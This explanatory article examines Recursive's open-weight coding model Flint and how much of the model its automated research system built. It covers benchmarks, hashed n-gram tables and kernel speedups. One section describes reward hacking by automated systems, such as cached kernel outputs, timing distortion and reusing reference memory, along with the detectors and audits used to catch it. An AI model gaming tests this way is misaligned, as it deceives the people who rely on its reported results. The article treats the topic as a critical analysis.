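# Flint, the laptop coding model that Recursive built largely with its own AI

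## Recursive, the release of Flint and the terms needed to follow it

Flint is a free AI model for writing and repairing computer code, small enough to run on a well-equipped laptop. Recursive, a startup with offices in San Francisco and London, released it on 21 October 2026. The company put it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use the model, change it and build it into a commercial product. In its launch post, *Introducing Flint*, Recursive recommends the model to programmers as a daily tool for work they want to keep on their own machines.

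Other free coding models of about this size already existed, and Flint would probably have interested mainly the people who run such models at home or at work if Recursive had built it in the usual way. The company has an automated research system, the Eureka Machine, which proposes ideas for building AI, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment. Recursive wrote that this system "helped develop nearly every part" of the data, methods and software behind Flint, and that a small team of people and AI agents built the model from scratch in under four months.

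### The company and its aim

In January 2026, months before Recursive had anything to show, its chief executive, Richard Socher, told interviewers in Davos and Munich that he had started a company to work on self-improving AI, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. He argued that "AI is code, and AI can code." GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an announcement from Alphabet's venture-capital arm, treats the same line as the core of the company's thesis. The reasoning is that AI models are made with software (programs that prepare the data, run the training and execute the finished model) and can now write software themselves, so a model can work on the software that produces its successors. The slogan leaves out the rest of research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running and paying for the computers to run them. Recursive wants to automate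 those decisions too, and has raised a good deal of money for computers.

The company came out of stealth, the startup term for working without publicity, on 13 May 2026. GV co-led its $650 million funding round, which valued Recursive at $4.65 billion. A later press release from Amazon (2026) lists the venture firm Greycroft as the other lead investor and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia as participants. Nvidia also makes one of the two kinds of hardware for which Recursive tuned Flint, so it gains from the model's success as both an investor and a hardware maker. Recursive then had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

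Investors backed Recursive largely because of its eight founders. Socher had been chief scientist at the business-software company Salesforce, which bought his earlier startup MetaMind, and he later founded the search engine You.com. *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence*, by the investor Amplify Partners, gives an enthusiastic account of the others' careers. Josh Tobin, the chief technology officer, was among the first 25 people at OpenAI and later led its Deep Research project. Tim Shi was also an early member of OpenAI and then co-founded Cresta, which analyses companies' customer calls. Yuandong Tian spent a decade at Meta, where he worked on making language models cheaper to train and run, and Caiming Xiong led applied research at Salesforce. Alexey Dosovitskiy is the first author of the Vision Transformer paper, which applied the architecture behind language models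 to images. Tim Rocktäschel is a professor at University College London and a former Google DeepMind scientist.

The eighth founder, Jeff Clune, has done the work closest to Recursive's purpose. He has long worked on algorithms modelled on biological evolution, and he co-wrote the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that work well. Four of Recursive's employees wrote that paper with him, according to GV, so some of the company's staff had already built a small system of the kind it now wants to build at scale.

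Amazon describes Recursive's aim as "recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The company plans to start with AI research. According to GV, it first wants to train a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which it would later turn to medicine, batteries and fusion. The founders are betting that AI systems will improve themselves without human intervention, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Flint falls well short of that by the company's own description, since people worked on it alongside the agents.

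The name "Eureka machine" refers to both a long-term ambition and a working tool. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk on 1 July, Socher (2026) called it "my version of going to Mars", meaning a machine that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's inventions. The Eureka Machine that worked on Flint is the much narrower system that Recursive was running in 2026.

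On 28 July Recursive announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to run its research system on AWS machines. The sum is nearly two-thirds of what the company raised in May. Flint is described as the work of a "small team", but even a few people can use a great deal of computing when their system runs many experiments in parallel.

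### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A parameter, also called a weight, is one of the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to compute its output. For example, a rule might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another. Those two numbers are its parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions come close to the prices of houses already sold. Flint has about 40 billion parameters, or 39.8 billion according to *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. A laptop running Flint has to store all of them, even though the model uses only about 2.5 billion at each step of its work.

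Each of those steps produces a token, which is a word or a fragment of text or code. A model might split the instruction `print(total)` into four tokens: "print", the opening bracket, "total" and the closing bracket. A language model ordinarily computes one token, adds it to the text so far and uses the longer text to compute the next, so developers measure a model's speed in tokens per second, and companies that host models usually charge by the token. Recursive reports that Flint produces more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip when working from a short text. At four tokens each, that is about thirty instructions like `print(total)` per second.

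A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters. A hospital's programmers who want a model that knows their own record-keeping software could download Flint, train it further on that software, and keep using the result even if Recursive shuts down. They could not do this with a closed model, such as the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic keeps the parameters on its own servers and users can only exchange text with the model. A developer can release a model's weights without publishing its training data or training code.

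This kind of openness lets people check only part of Recursive's story. Anyone who downloads Flint can measure how fast it runs and how well it codes, but they can't tell from the 40 billion numbers they download whether a person or an AI system chose the training method.

### Coding agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Recursive built Flint as a coding agent, which works directly on a project's files instead of giving the user a few lines of code to copy in by hand, as a chatbot might. If a user asks it to find out why a calendar program shows the wrong day in February, it might search the files for the code that handles leap years, change a line, run the program's tests, find that one still fails, and change a second line.

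The model produces only text. Other software, which developers call the harness, opens the files and runs the tests. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, describes the harness as software wrapped around a language model that lets the model decide what to do next at each step. In the calendar example, the model writes a command to run the tests. The harness runs the command and adds the resulting error message to the text from which the model computes its next step. A badly designed harness can lower a good model's score, for instance by cutting off long error messages, so a coding score reflects both the model and the harness. Recursive used the harness mini-swe-agent for two of its tests of Flint and Terminus 2 for a third.

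Such scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark might consist of 200 real bug reports, each with automatic checks that pass only if the bug is gone. A model that fixes 120 of the bugs at its first attempt scores 60%. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, Recursive averaged Flint's results over at least five attempts. It reported results for six benchmarks, four on programming and two on how exactly a model follows instructions.

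Automated research also relies on benchmarks, because a system like the Eureka Machine needs some score to tell a good idea from a bad one. It will tend to find whatever raises that score. Recursive speaks of reaching top results on its "target benchmarks". High scores on benchmarks that a developer targeted are weaker evidence of general skill than high scores on benchmarks it had never used, whether people or an AI system did the targeting.

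### What running a model locally gives and costs

The strongest coding models run in data centres. A programmer sends a request over the internet to the company's computers, often with parts of the code, and they send back an answer. Running a model locally means running it on the programmer's own computer. Recursive lists the benefits as working offline, keeping data on the machine and avoiding hosting companies' fees.

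Those fees add up quickly with agents, because every file an agent opens and every error message it receives adds tokens to the bill. Privacy can matter more than money to some users. A bank that forbids its staff to send source code outside the company may be unable to use a hosted model at all. The privacy of a local model also depends on the harness. If the harness gives the model a web search tool, the model's search queries leave the computer.

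The user has to buy the hardware instead, and the laptops in question are expensive. The MacBook in Recursive's speed tests had 48 gigabytes of memory, according to 杨, and the Nvidia machine in the launch post has 64.

Running locally also limits Flint's capability, because a laptop has room for far fewer parameters than a data centre. Recursive warns that Flint "may need more guidance" than the bigger closed models, and advises users to break complex tasks into smaller pieces with explicit instructions. Someone moving a program to a new database, for example, would follow this advice by planning the move and giving Flint one piece at a time, though they might trust a stronger hosted model with more of the planning.

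### Why people took Flint as a sign of self-improving AI

Flint is not among the most capable models, so the interest in it comes from an older idea, recursive self-improvement. In this process, an AI system improves the system that does the improving, so later rounds start from a better improver. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement".

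People now use the term loosely. Axios applied it to models that keep learning after their developers finish training them, but a model can pick up new facts every day without getting better at improving AI.

By the time Flint appeared, the large AI companies were trying to build what Good had speculated about. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher", and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic said Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. Most of that work stays inside the companies, whereas Flint was a finished model that anyone could download. It also came from a company founded to pursue self-improvement, which credited its own AI with a part in nearly all of the model. Recursive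 called Flint a starting point for "a research process that improves with each model it produces". That comes close to the definition above, but it describes what the company plans to do next.

News coverage claimed more than Recursive had. Recursive said that AI had helped with nearly every part of building Flint, but the headline of Constantin (2026) was *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. The article itself stayed closer to Recursive's wording. In the Netherlands, WATTBA's *Gratis programmeermodel voor de laptop is grotendeels door AI zelf ontwikkeld* (2026) reported that AI itself had largely developed the model, and presented it as a first step toward AI that improves itself.

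The two descriptions can mean very different things. An editor who comments on every chapter of a book and an assistant who drafts every chapter for the author to correct have both helped with every part of it, though the editor may not have written a page. Recursive's sentence is true in both cases, but the headlines would be right only in the second.

Outsiders have few ways to find out which case is closer to the truth. Axios reported in January on a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its researchers warned that policymakers could not reliably see how far AI companies had automated their research and depended too much on what the companies chose to disclose. Nearly everything known about the Eureka Machine's part in building Flint comes from Recursive, which has investors to satisfy and a thesis to prove. How much of the work did the AI do, and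 what does that imply for the idea of AI that improves itself?

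## Tests of Recursive's research system before Flint

Recursive first published evidence about the Eureka Machine on 11 June 2026, four months before it released Flint. The evidence was the system's results on three public benchmarks. The first task was to train the best small language model possible in five minutes, the second was to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and the third was to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Other people and AI systems had already worked on all three, so there were existing scores to beat. Recursive also released the programs its system had produced, so outsiders can run them.

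### The research loop

The system works toward a target score. It proposes an idea, writes the code for it, runs an experiment, checks the result, and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment.

Suppose the goal is to reduce a small model's error after five minutes of training. The system might propose adjusting the parameters in bigger steps at the start. It edits the training program, runs it for five minutes and checks the score. A better score could be due to chance, because training begins from random numbers and the same program scores slightly differently each time. The system therefore repeats the run from other random starting points, called seeds, and looks for signs that the new program has exploited a flaw in the test. If the bigger steps helped early but made training unstable later, the next experiment might shrink them sooner.

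The system runs many such lines of experiment in parallel over long periods, and keeps useful findings from earlier ones. It also combines promising lines. Each combination has to be tested, because two changes that save two seconds each might save four together, or only two if they remove the same delay.

In his July talk, Socher summarized the loop as ideation, implementation and validation, and argued that almost every science works this way. He said that using such a system to improve some other small AI is a milestone but "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In all three tests, the system improved other programs rather than itself.

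### A language model trained in five minutes

The first benchmark comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's NanoChat autoresearch project. Contestants start with a program that trains a small language model on one graphics chip for five minutes, and they rewrite it to produce a better model. The score, in bits per byte, is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Better predictions require fewer bits, so lower scores are better.

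Karpathy had let an agent work on the problem overnight. A public effort, autoresearch@home, then brought in several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive removed what it called minor reward hacks from that group's best program, ran it with ten seeds and got an average of 0.9372 bits per byte. The Eureka Machine began from the same starting program as Karpathy's agent and reached a lower figure, 0.9109, in what Socher said was a little more than a day or two. Socher's team also reported that the group's best program needed roughly 1.3 times as much training time as its own to match Karpathy's overnight result.

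Karpathy's starting program already contained some clever design choices, so people deserve part of the credit for 0.9109. Recursive therefore ran the system again from a much plainer program, with a standard architecture and training method. The score fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, which was slightly better than the public group's result. The drop was about 84% of the difference between the plain program's score and 0.9109.

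### Hashed tables of token pairs

Several changes contributed to these scores, and one of the biggest gains came from a memory for short phrases that needed little computation. A language model relates each token to earlier ones through attention. At each position, attention assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds up their lists of numbers, called values, in proportion to those weights. In Karpathy's program, part of each value already came from a learned table with one row per token, so "York" got the same row whether it came after "New" or "Duke of".

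The Eureka Machine added tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens (bigrams and trigrams), so "York" after "New" can fetch a row that reflects the pair. Storing a row for every possible combination would take far too much memory, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens makes 100 million pairs and a trillion triples. Hashing avoids this by using a fixed arithmetic rule to turn each pair into a row number in a much smaller table, though unrelated pairs sometimes share a row. Learned gates control how much of the fetched row the model mixes into the value, so training can reduce the table's influence where it doesn't help.

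Fetching a row takes very little computation. This matters a lot in a five-minute run, because the other ways of picking up short phrases, such as more attention, use up training time.

In his talk Socher offered the tables as an example of "truly interesting novel ideas", as opposed to careful tuning of settings. The trigrams and the route through attention values may have been new, but hashed tables of token pairs were already public. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the successive records in the NanoGPT Speedrun, the second of Recursive's benchmarks. One of them, "Bigram Hash Embedding", cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. A later refinement of the same table brought the record to 79.68 seconds, the time Recursive set out to beat in June.

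Recursive acknowledged that the run from the plain program "does not necessarily prove independent rediscovery", because the language models inside the system may know many public techniques, including those of autoresearch@home. The run does show that the system can pick methods that work and combine them without a good program to start from. People who compete in the Speedrun also rely on this skill. More of their total speedup has come from methods imported from elsewhere than from methods invented for the contest.

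### The NanoGPT Speedrun

Speedrun contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training must bring the model's error on unseen text down to 3.28, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-2. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes, and nearly a hundred records followed.

Recursive reported that its system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Wang (2026) gave 77.34 seconds in a post on X the same day. The 2.8% gain was respectable for that stage of the contest, as the previous three records had saved 3.1%, 0.7% and 1.8%. In his slides, Socher compared it with 83 "human" contributions, though he told the audience that the contributors had often worked with AI.

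The system also started from an old solution that took about 15 minutes, and cut the time to about 185 seconds. The new solution was almost five times as fast, but still took more than twice as long as the record at the time. Brunborg's list of records starts at 214.2 seconds in January 2025, and the third record is already below 185 seconds. The system did much worse here than in the plain-program test on NanoChat, where it beat the public best.

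Recursive's lead was brief. Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 seconds to 76.26, with no entry at 77.5. It identifies records by method, not by contestant, so Recursive's changes may be listed under another time or not at all. Further records lowered the time to 67.56 seconds, and then a set of changes that included a hashed table with 84.6 million rows cut it to 39.9.

In October Herman Brunborg, working with AI, reported a time of 6.7 seconds. He had noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle while the graphics chips did the training, so he used the idle processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text, recording which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The contest's scoring text includes a line from *The Merchant of Venice*, "If you prick us, do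 we not bleed?", and other passages that occur only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On such passages a model without hints has an error of 3.4 to 4.6, and Brunborg's has 0.03 to 0.19. Most of his gain came from more common phrases, such as birthday wishes.

The hints take the idea behind the hashed tables much further, by storing common sequences so that the model doesn't have to learn them. They also show that at least 73 seconds could have been saved in June, of which the Eureka Machine saved about two. Human contestants had missed the rest for two years as well, so this is hardly a failure of the system, but "state of the art" meant only that Recursive's result was slightly ahead of what others had tried.

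### Faster kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. AI models run the same kernels over and over, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and use. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes Nvidia's benchmark of the same name, which consists of 235 kernel-writing tasks taken from 124 AI models.

SOL stands for "speed of light", the benchmark's name for the time a perfect kernel would take at the limit of the hardware. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, write the score out as follows, where B is the time of a standard kernel, L the limit and K the time of the new kernel:

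score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

A new kernel that matches the standard one scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the standard kernel takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20, a kernel that takes 60 scores 80 / (40 + 80), or 0.67.

The Eureka Machine raised the best average score over the 235 kernels from 0.699 to 0.754. Recursive calls this an "18% reduction in gap" because the gain of 0.055 is 18% of the 0.301 by which the earlier best fell short of a perfect 1.0. For the kernel in the example, the same rise in score would cut the runtime from about 54 microseconds to 46.

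According to Socher, the system took a couple of days, and nobody on his team had made a career of writing kernels. His slides list scores of 0.564 for Cursor's rival AI system and 0.690 for doubleAI's. They leave out Nvidia's own agent, for which *SOL-ExecBench* reported a median of 0.732 in March. A median can't be compared directly with an average, because a few very slow kernels lower an average but barely change a median. Still, Nvidia's figure suggests that Recursive's lead over the best earlier work may have been smaller than the slides imply.

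Others overtook this record too. The data company Databricks led in July, followed in November by an Amazon team with CompoundingKernel, which also writes kernels by repeated experiment. On 11 November, CompoundingKernel ranked first on three of the benchmark's four leaderboards, with averages of 0.823, 0.819 and 0.910. Those three boards cover 209 of the 235 tasks, and the team didn't publish scores for the other 26. If those 26 kernels averaged only 0.1, the overall average would still equal Recursive's 0.754. All 26 passed the benchmark's correctness checks, so the true overall average is almost certainly well above 0.754.

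Qu and colleagues describe their system in more detail than Recursive has described the Eureka Machine, and their account gives some idea of what such a result requires. Each task has an archive of every correct kernel so far. A controller, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on and writes one direction to try. Another copy of Claude then writes the new kernel and times it. More than a thousand of these agents ran at once.

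The archive keeps slow kernels as well as fast ones, an idea the team took from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting agent that Recursive's Jeff Clune worked on. This helped on a task where the best kernel ran 9.7 times as fast as the standard one. The controller asked for a new design of one part, and the first attempt ran only 1.5 times as fast as the standard kernel. The next attempt reached 7.1 times. A third agent put the new part into the best kernel at that point and reached 14.0 times, and later versions built from that kernel eventually reached 27.4 times.

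The Amazon team also tested how much Claude's judgement contributed by comparing Claude with a simple formula for choosing which kernel to build on. Each had 24 hours. Claude did better on 35 of 38 tasks, but mostly because it ran more experiments rather than choosing better ones. It produced 2.4 times as many correct kernels in that time, and when the team compared equal numbers of attempts, Claude did better on only 15 tasks.

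Qu and colleagues call their system "self-improving", but its language model never changed. The kernels and the surrounding software improved, with people approving the software fixes. People also moved computing power toward tasks where the system was close behind the leader. An AI can therefore get a leading score on this benchmark without getting better at research, so Recursive's lower score in June can't be evidence that its AI did.

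### Reward hacking and the checks against it

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended task. A system that tries thousands of programs and keeps whichever score best will find such flaws even if no one instructs it to.

Recursive's team found kernels that returned cached outputs. The benchmark runs a kernel many times to get a reliable timing, so a kernel can compute the answer once, store it and return the copy on every later run. Such a kernel looks extremely fast but would be useless in a real model, where the inputs keep changing. The team also found tricks that distorted the timing. A program can do this by, for instance, moving part of its work outside the timed period.

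In 2025 a system called the AI CUDA Engineer seemed to have made kernels a hundred times faster, until an outsider traced the speedup to a flaw in the test that let a kernel reuse memory from the reference solution. Qu and colleagues also cite a stricter re-test of an older kernel benchmark, in which the best model's speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its code was slower than the code it was supposed to improve. Nvidia's developers rejected 589 of their own agents' submissions on SOL-ExecBench (14.5%) as reward hacks.

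Recursive responded with a hack detector, which it kept revising, and with reviews by people and AI. Socher said the team had also worked with Nvidia to make sure no hacks remained in the kernels. Nvidia knows its own benchmark well, but it is an investor in Recursive and so isn't a disinterested judge. On NanoChat, Recursive itself decided what counted as a hack in the rival program before measuring its own lead over that program. Outsiders can check that decision only by rerunning the programs.

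Some cases are hard to classify as hacks or legitimate optimizations. For about a third of the run, the Amazon system's kernels for one task contained several versions of the same code, timed them on first use and kept the fastest. Ordinary software does this too. The team decided it was a hack and banned it. The kernel lost 6% of its speed, which later versions regained.

Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and the agents write them faster than people can read them. The team therefore set twelve checks for the kernels it submitted to the benchmark's website. These include input sizes that the benchmark never uses, extreme values, a search for memory errors and a daily audit of the commands the agents had typed. Most of the kernels it didn't submit had to pass only the benchmark's own correctness test. One kernel passed on every input size but failed on extreme values.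 The team dropped it, which lowered the team's result from 1.62 times the standard speed to 0.48 times. The checks also had faults, and for a while the scoring program accepted kernels that had completed only part of the test.

### Quick experiments and slow ones

Recursive chose the three benchmarks partly because they suit automated research. Their scores are clear and vary little between runs, and the team could harden the tests against cheating. The benchmarks are also fast, so a system can try many ideas that fail. Each NanoChat experiment takes five minutes, which means one chip can run 288 in a day.

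Much of the work on a model like Flint produces slower and less clear results. A team may have to train a 40-billion-parameter model for days to find out whether a new set of training examples makes it better at repairing code, and then run a benchmark on which scores vary from one attempt to the next. Researchers often test ideas on a small model first, but what helps a small model may not help a larger one. Hashed tables are valuable when a model has five minutes to learn common phrases, but might add little when it has weeks. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own tests on a version of the Speedrun, wrote in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it had no "strong conviction" that methods from such contests would scale or be useful in real training.

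Kernel improvements carry over more directly, because a faster kernel saves time in any model that uses the same operation on the same chip. The June results therefore make it quite plausible that the Eureka Machine helped make Flint fast, but they are much weaker evidence that it could choose good training data or decide what kind of model to build.

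## Recursive's account of what its AI did on Flint

Recursive called building Flint "a practical test" of the Eureka Machine. It was a harder test than the June benchmarks, because a useful model needs good training data and a long training run as well as fast programs. Recursive ran and judged the test itself, and reported the result in its launch post. Outsiders can check some of its statements against the files Recursive published, but others are only a word or two long and can't be checked.

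### The work on Flint, stage by stage

Recursive credits the system with contributions to seven kinds of work: architecture, data, optimizer, training recipe, infrastructure, quantization and kernels. The architecture is the model's internal layout, which developers settle before the main training run. The data are the text and code a model learns from. An optimizer is the rule for how far to adjust each parameter after each batch of examples. A training recipe covers the rest of the plan, such as how much code to mix with ordinary text and when to switch from copying examples to attempting tasks. Infrastructure is the software that spreads the training over many chips and restarts it when one fails. After training, developers can quantize the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits each, and write kernels that run it quickly on a particular chip.

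| Stage | What Recursive credits to the Eureka Machine | Detail in the launch post | What could bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A contribution | Named only | A description of the data, and test runs with and without the system's choices |
| Optimizers | A contribution | Named only | The training code, and runs against a standard optimizer |
| Training recipes | A contribution | Named only | The training schedule, and results for the recipes that lost |
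| Infrastructure | A contribution | Named only | The training software and its history of changes |
| Architecture | Trying out different layouts | Starting design, final design and the aim of the search | The weights, for the final design; a list of rejected designs, for the search |
| Quantization | Finding a way to shrink the model, and a training stage to restore accuracy | The method and two results | Scores for the model before and after shrinking |
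| Kernels | Writing kernels for Apple and Nvidia hardware | The operations and the chips | The code, and its speed on those machines |

Data and training recipes largely decide how well a model codes, but Recursive only names them, without saying what the Eureka Machine contributed to either. A contribution to the data could be anything from writing a script that deletes duplicate files to inventing a reliable way to remove broken bug repairs from a collection gathered online. The latter would be more impressive than speeding up a kernel, because a model trained on broken repairs may learn to write repairs that look right but fail their tests.

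Other developers disclose more about these stages. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*, the description that accompanies a rival model, divides the training into stages and lists the subjects of the fine-tuning data, including code, maths, science and tool use. It also names GRPO as the method for the stage in which the model practises tasks. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. In a technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) said that it used no text from language models in the first and longest phase of training, avoided open-source training datasets, and tried to remove AI-written material from what it had collected.

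Statements like Microsoft's help show who deserves credit for a model, because developers often train a new model on solutions written by an older, stronger one. Some of the new model's skill then comes from whoever built the older one. Recursive built Flint "from scratch", which ordinarily means that training began with random parameters instead of an existing model's. A model trained from scratch can still learn from another company's model through its data, and Recursive's account of the build leaves open whether Flint did.

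Recursive may have had innocent reasons for the uneven detail. Anyone who downloads Flint can see its architecture, so describing it gave nothing away, whereas publishing a good data recipe would help competitors. The company also presented the speed work as one example of how the system's contributions build on each other, and architecture, quantization and kernels are the stages that affect speed. Its silence about data is therefore poor evidence that the system did little work on data. But that silence leaves Recursive's word as almost the only evidence of the system's skill with data, since the June results add little.

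For the three stages described in more detail, the published files can confirm the result, such as an output layer stored in 4 bits, but not who chose it. Establishing that would require dated records of the proposals, the code changes, the results and the messages people sent to the system. A code repository's history would help only a little, because it records which account submitted each change, and engineers often submit an agent's code under their own names.

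Two published figures come closer to measuring how useful the work was. Recursive reports that the system's method for restoring accuracy after quantization took nearly half as many training steps as the company's own baseline method, but it doesn't say whether a person or the system designed the baseline, or how much effort went into making it good. According to Constantin, Nvidia reported that the custom code sped up Flint by 55% on its RTX Spark machines. A skilled kernel engineer might have achieved 30% or 70%, and without knowing that figure, readers can't tell much from the 55% about what the AI added.

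### From "helped develop" to "built by"

Recursive's statement that its AI "helped develop nearly every part" of Flint could be true even if the AI did much less of the work than the headlines' "largely" implies. Suppose that building a model consists of ten equal parts and that the AI worked on nine of them. It would have done 9% of the total work if it did a tenth of each part, and 81% if it did nine-tenths.

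Some of the coverage made both claims on a single page. Constantin's article had a second headline in which Flint was "largely built by its own AI", but in the page's summary for search engines, the AI only helped. The article also links to a TechCrunch story from the day of the release whose address ends in "it says was largely built by AI", which attributes the stronger claim to Recursive. The launch post doesn't make a claim that strong. Somebody at the company may have made it to a reporter, or an editor may have condensed the phrase "nearly every part".

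The headline of 杨 is harder to interpret. Its second half translates roughly as "RSI trained from scratch, completed in four months". Readers who know the abbreviation will probably think recursive self-improvement produced the model, but the company also goes by Recursive Superintelligence, so "RSI" may refer only to the company that trained it. The article gives Flint's size, speed and scores but doesn't discuss how people and AI divided the work.

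*Recursive Flint Puts a Fast Agentic Coding Model on Developers' Laptops* (Smith, 2026) describes Flint as built "with help from" the Eureka Machine. This description is more modest than the other versions and closest to the evidence.

Recursive made a stronger claim about its June results. When it published them, Socher wrote that the system, not the team, had invented the code and ideas behind them, according to a paraphrase of his post in Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026). The company had a strong commercial reason to repeat that claim about Flint if it could. It used the word "helped" instead, which suggests that people did more on Flint than in the June tests. The inference isn't strong, since a company may word a product launch more carefully than a chief executive words a social media post. It does fit the work, because people have far less to decide in a five-minute training contest than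 in building a new model.

### What people did

The launch post doesn't make clear which work the Eureka Machine did and which the team did. Recursive first writes that "we optimized the entire inference stack", meaning everything involved in running the finished model, from how its parameters are stored to the kernels. It later credits the Eureka Machine with searching for the quantization method and optimizing how the model runs. Both passages describe the same work, so "we" may include the Eureka Machine, or people may have directed work that the Eureka Machine carried out.

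The word "team" has the same problem. Recursive writes that a "small team of people and agents" built Flint, which counts the agents as members, but also that the system's discoveries "helped our small team", which makes the system a tool the team used. The agents on the team may not even be part of the Eureka Machine. Programmers at most AI companies now use coding agents all day, and any such company could truthfully say that AI had helped with nearly every part of its next model. Recursive says the Eureka Machine, unlike an ordinary coding agent, also chooses which experiment to run next. The important question is therefore how many of those choices it made for Flint, and how much they mattered.

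Socher has described in general terms how he expects people and AI to divide the work. In his July talk he joked that companies should perhaps "fire all the AI engineers" and have them manage an AI engineer instead, which would spare them "the nitty gritty". People would still set the aims, while the AI did the detailed work. In an interview for *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (Brandom, 2026), he described a stricter, longer-term standard, in which the generation, implementation and validation of research ideas would all be automatic. That process would leave no job for an engineer managing the AI.

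The launch post contains a few clues about which arrangement applied to Flint. The company wanted a coding model that would run quickly on a laptop. Recursive writes that "we started by searching" for an architecture that would use fewer parameters per token, so the goal was set before the Eureka Machine began exploring designs. The search started from a design with 35 billion parameters. Recursive doesn't say who picked that design, and a search's result can depend heavily on its starting point. In June, for example, the system beat the Speedrun record, but a separate run from an old solution ended at more than twice the record time.

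A bigger gap in the account is that Recursive doesn't say who or what decided to train the full model. It says the chosen design was "projected" to offer the best combination of speed and coding performance, so the choice rested on a forecast, presumably from smaller or shorter training runs. Going ahead with the full run was probably the most expensive single decision in the project. If the forecast was wrong, the company would have lost weeks and a good deal of computing time. Most companies would want a person to approve such a step.

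Long training runs also go wrong in ways that need judgement. For example, the model's error might suddenly jump in the third week because of a faulty chip, corrupted files or steps that are too large. The team must then decide whether to restart from an earlier copy, skip the suspect data or change the settings. An AI system that handled such problems alone would have shown considerable skill, and much more than one that only alerted an engineer, though both would have contributed to the infrastructure. Recursive's account of the build mentions no failures, so it doesn't show whether the AI or its engineers fixed any that occurred.

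People and AI reviewers both checked the system's programs for reward hacking in the June results. Flint would need a similar check, because a system that chooses its own training data could raise a benchmark score by including examples that resemble the test. Recursive describes no such review of Flint's data and recipes.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

Even a complete record would leave some room for argument. Suppose an engineer has a design that produces 100 tokens per second on a laptop and wants a faster one that codes equally well. She decides to vary the number of sub-networks in the model, how many of them it uses for each token, and how wide they are. She allows three values for each, which makes 27 designs. An AI system writes the code, trains a small version of every design and finds one that reaches 120 tokens per second with no loss of coding skill. The engineer reviews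 the results and accepts that design.

The AI ran all 27 experiments, so it did nearly all the labour. Without the AI, nobody would have run the experiments, and without the engineer, the AI would have had no goal or list of designs. In either case the speed would have stayed at 100 tokens per second, so each was necessary for the whole gain of 20. Crediting each with the gain that would be lost without them gives a total of 40, twice the real gain. Splitting the gain evenly, 10 each, gives the right total but is only a convention.

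It is more useful to compare the AI's work with what a replacement would have done. A programmer could write a short script that tries the 27 designs in turn and finds the same winner. In that case the AI saved the time it takes to write the script, perhaps a day. The AI contributed more if it noticed that none of the 27 designs was much faster because something outside the list was slowing them all down, and proposed fixing that instead. No script would have done that, and the engineer hadn't thought of it.

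Recursive's description of the architecture search resembles the first version of this story. The system started from a given design and explored "different expert configurations and widths", where experts are the model's sub-networks. Recursive doesn't say whether people set the range of options or how cleverly the system searched within it. The quantization work looks more like the second version, since Recursive says the system went "against common practice" by storing the output layer with only 4 bits. But engineers know of this option even if they usually avoid it, and a person could have put it on a list of things to try.

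Amazon's CompoundingKernel made this kind of comparison when it tested Claude against a simple formula. Recursive could do the same with its architecture search by giving a simple search program the same starting design and computing budget, and checking whether it finds an equally good design.

### What it would take to measure the AI's share

The easiest facts for Recursive to supply would be how many people worked on Flint and for how many hours. It calls the team small but gives no figure. In May the whole company had fewer than 30 employees. If it had stayed that size and everyone had worked on Flint for the full four months, the total would be just under ten person-years. The real total could be much lower, or higher if the company hired over the summer. Five people building a competitive model in four months would be much stronger evidence for the system than thirty people doing so.

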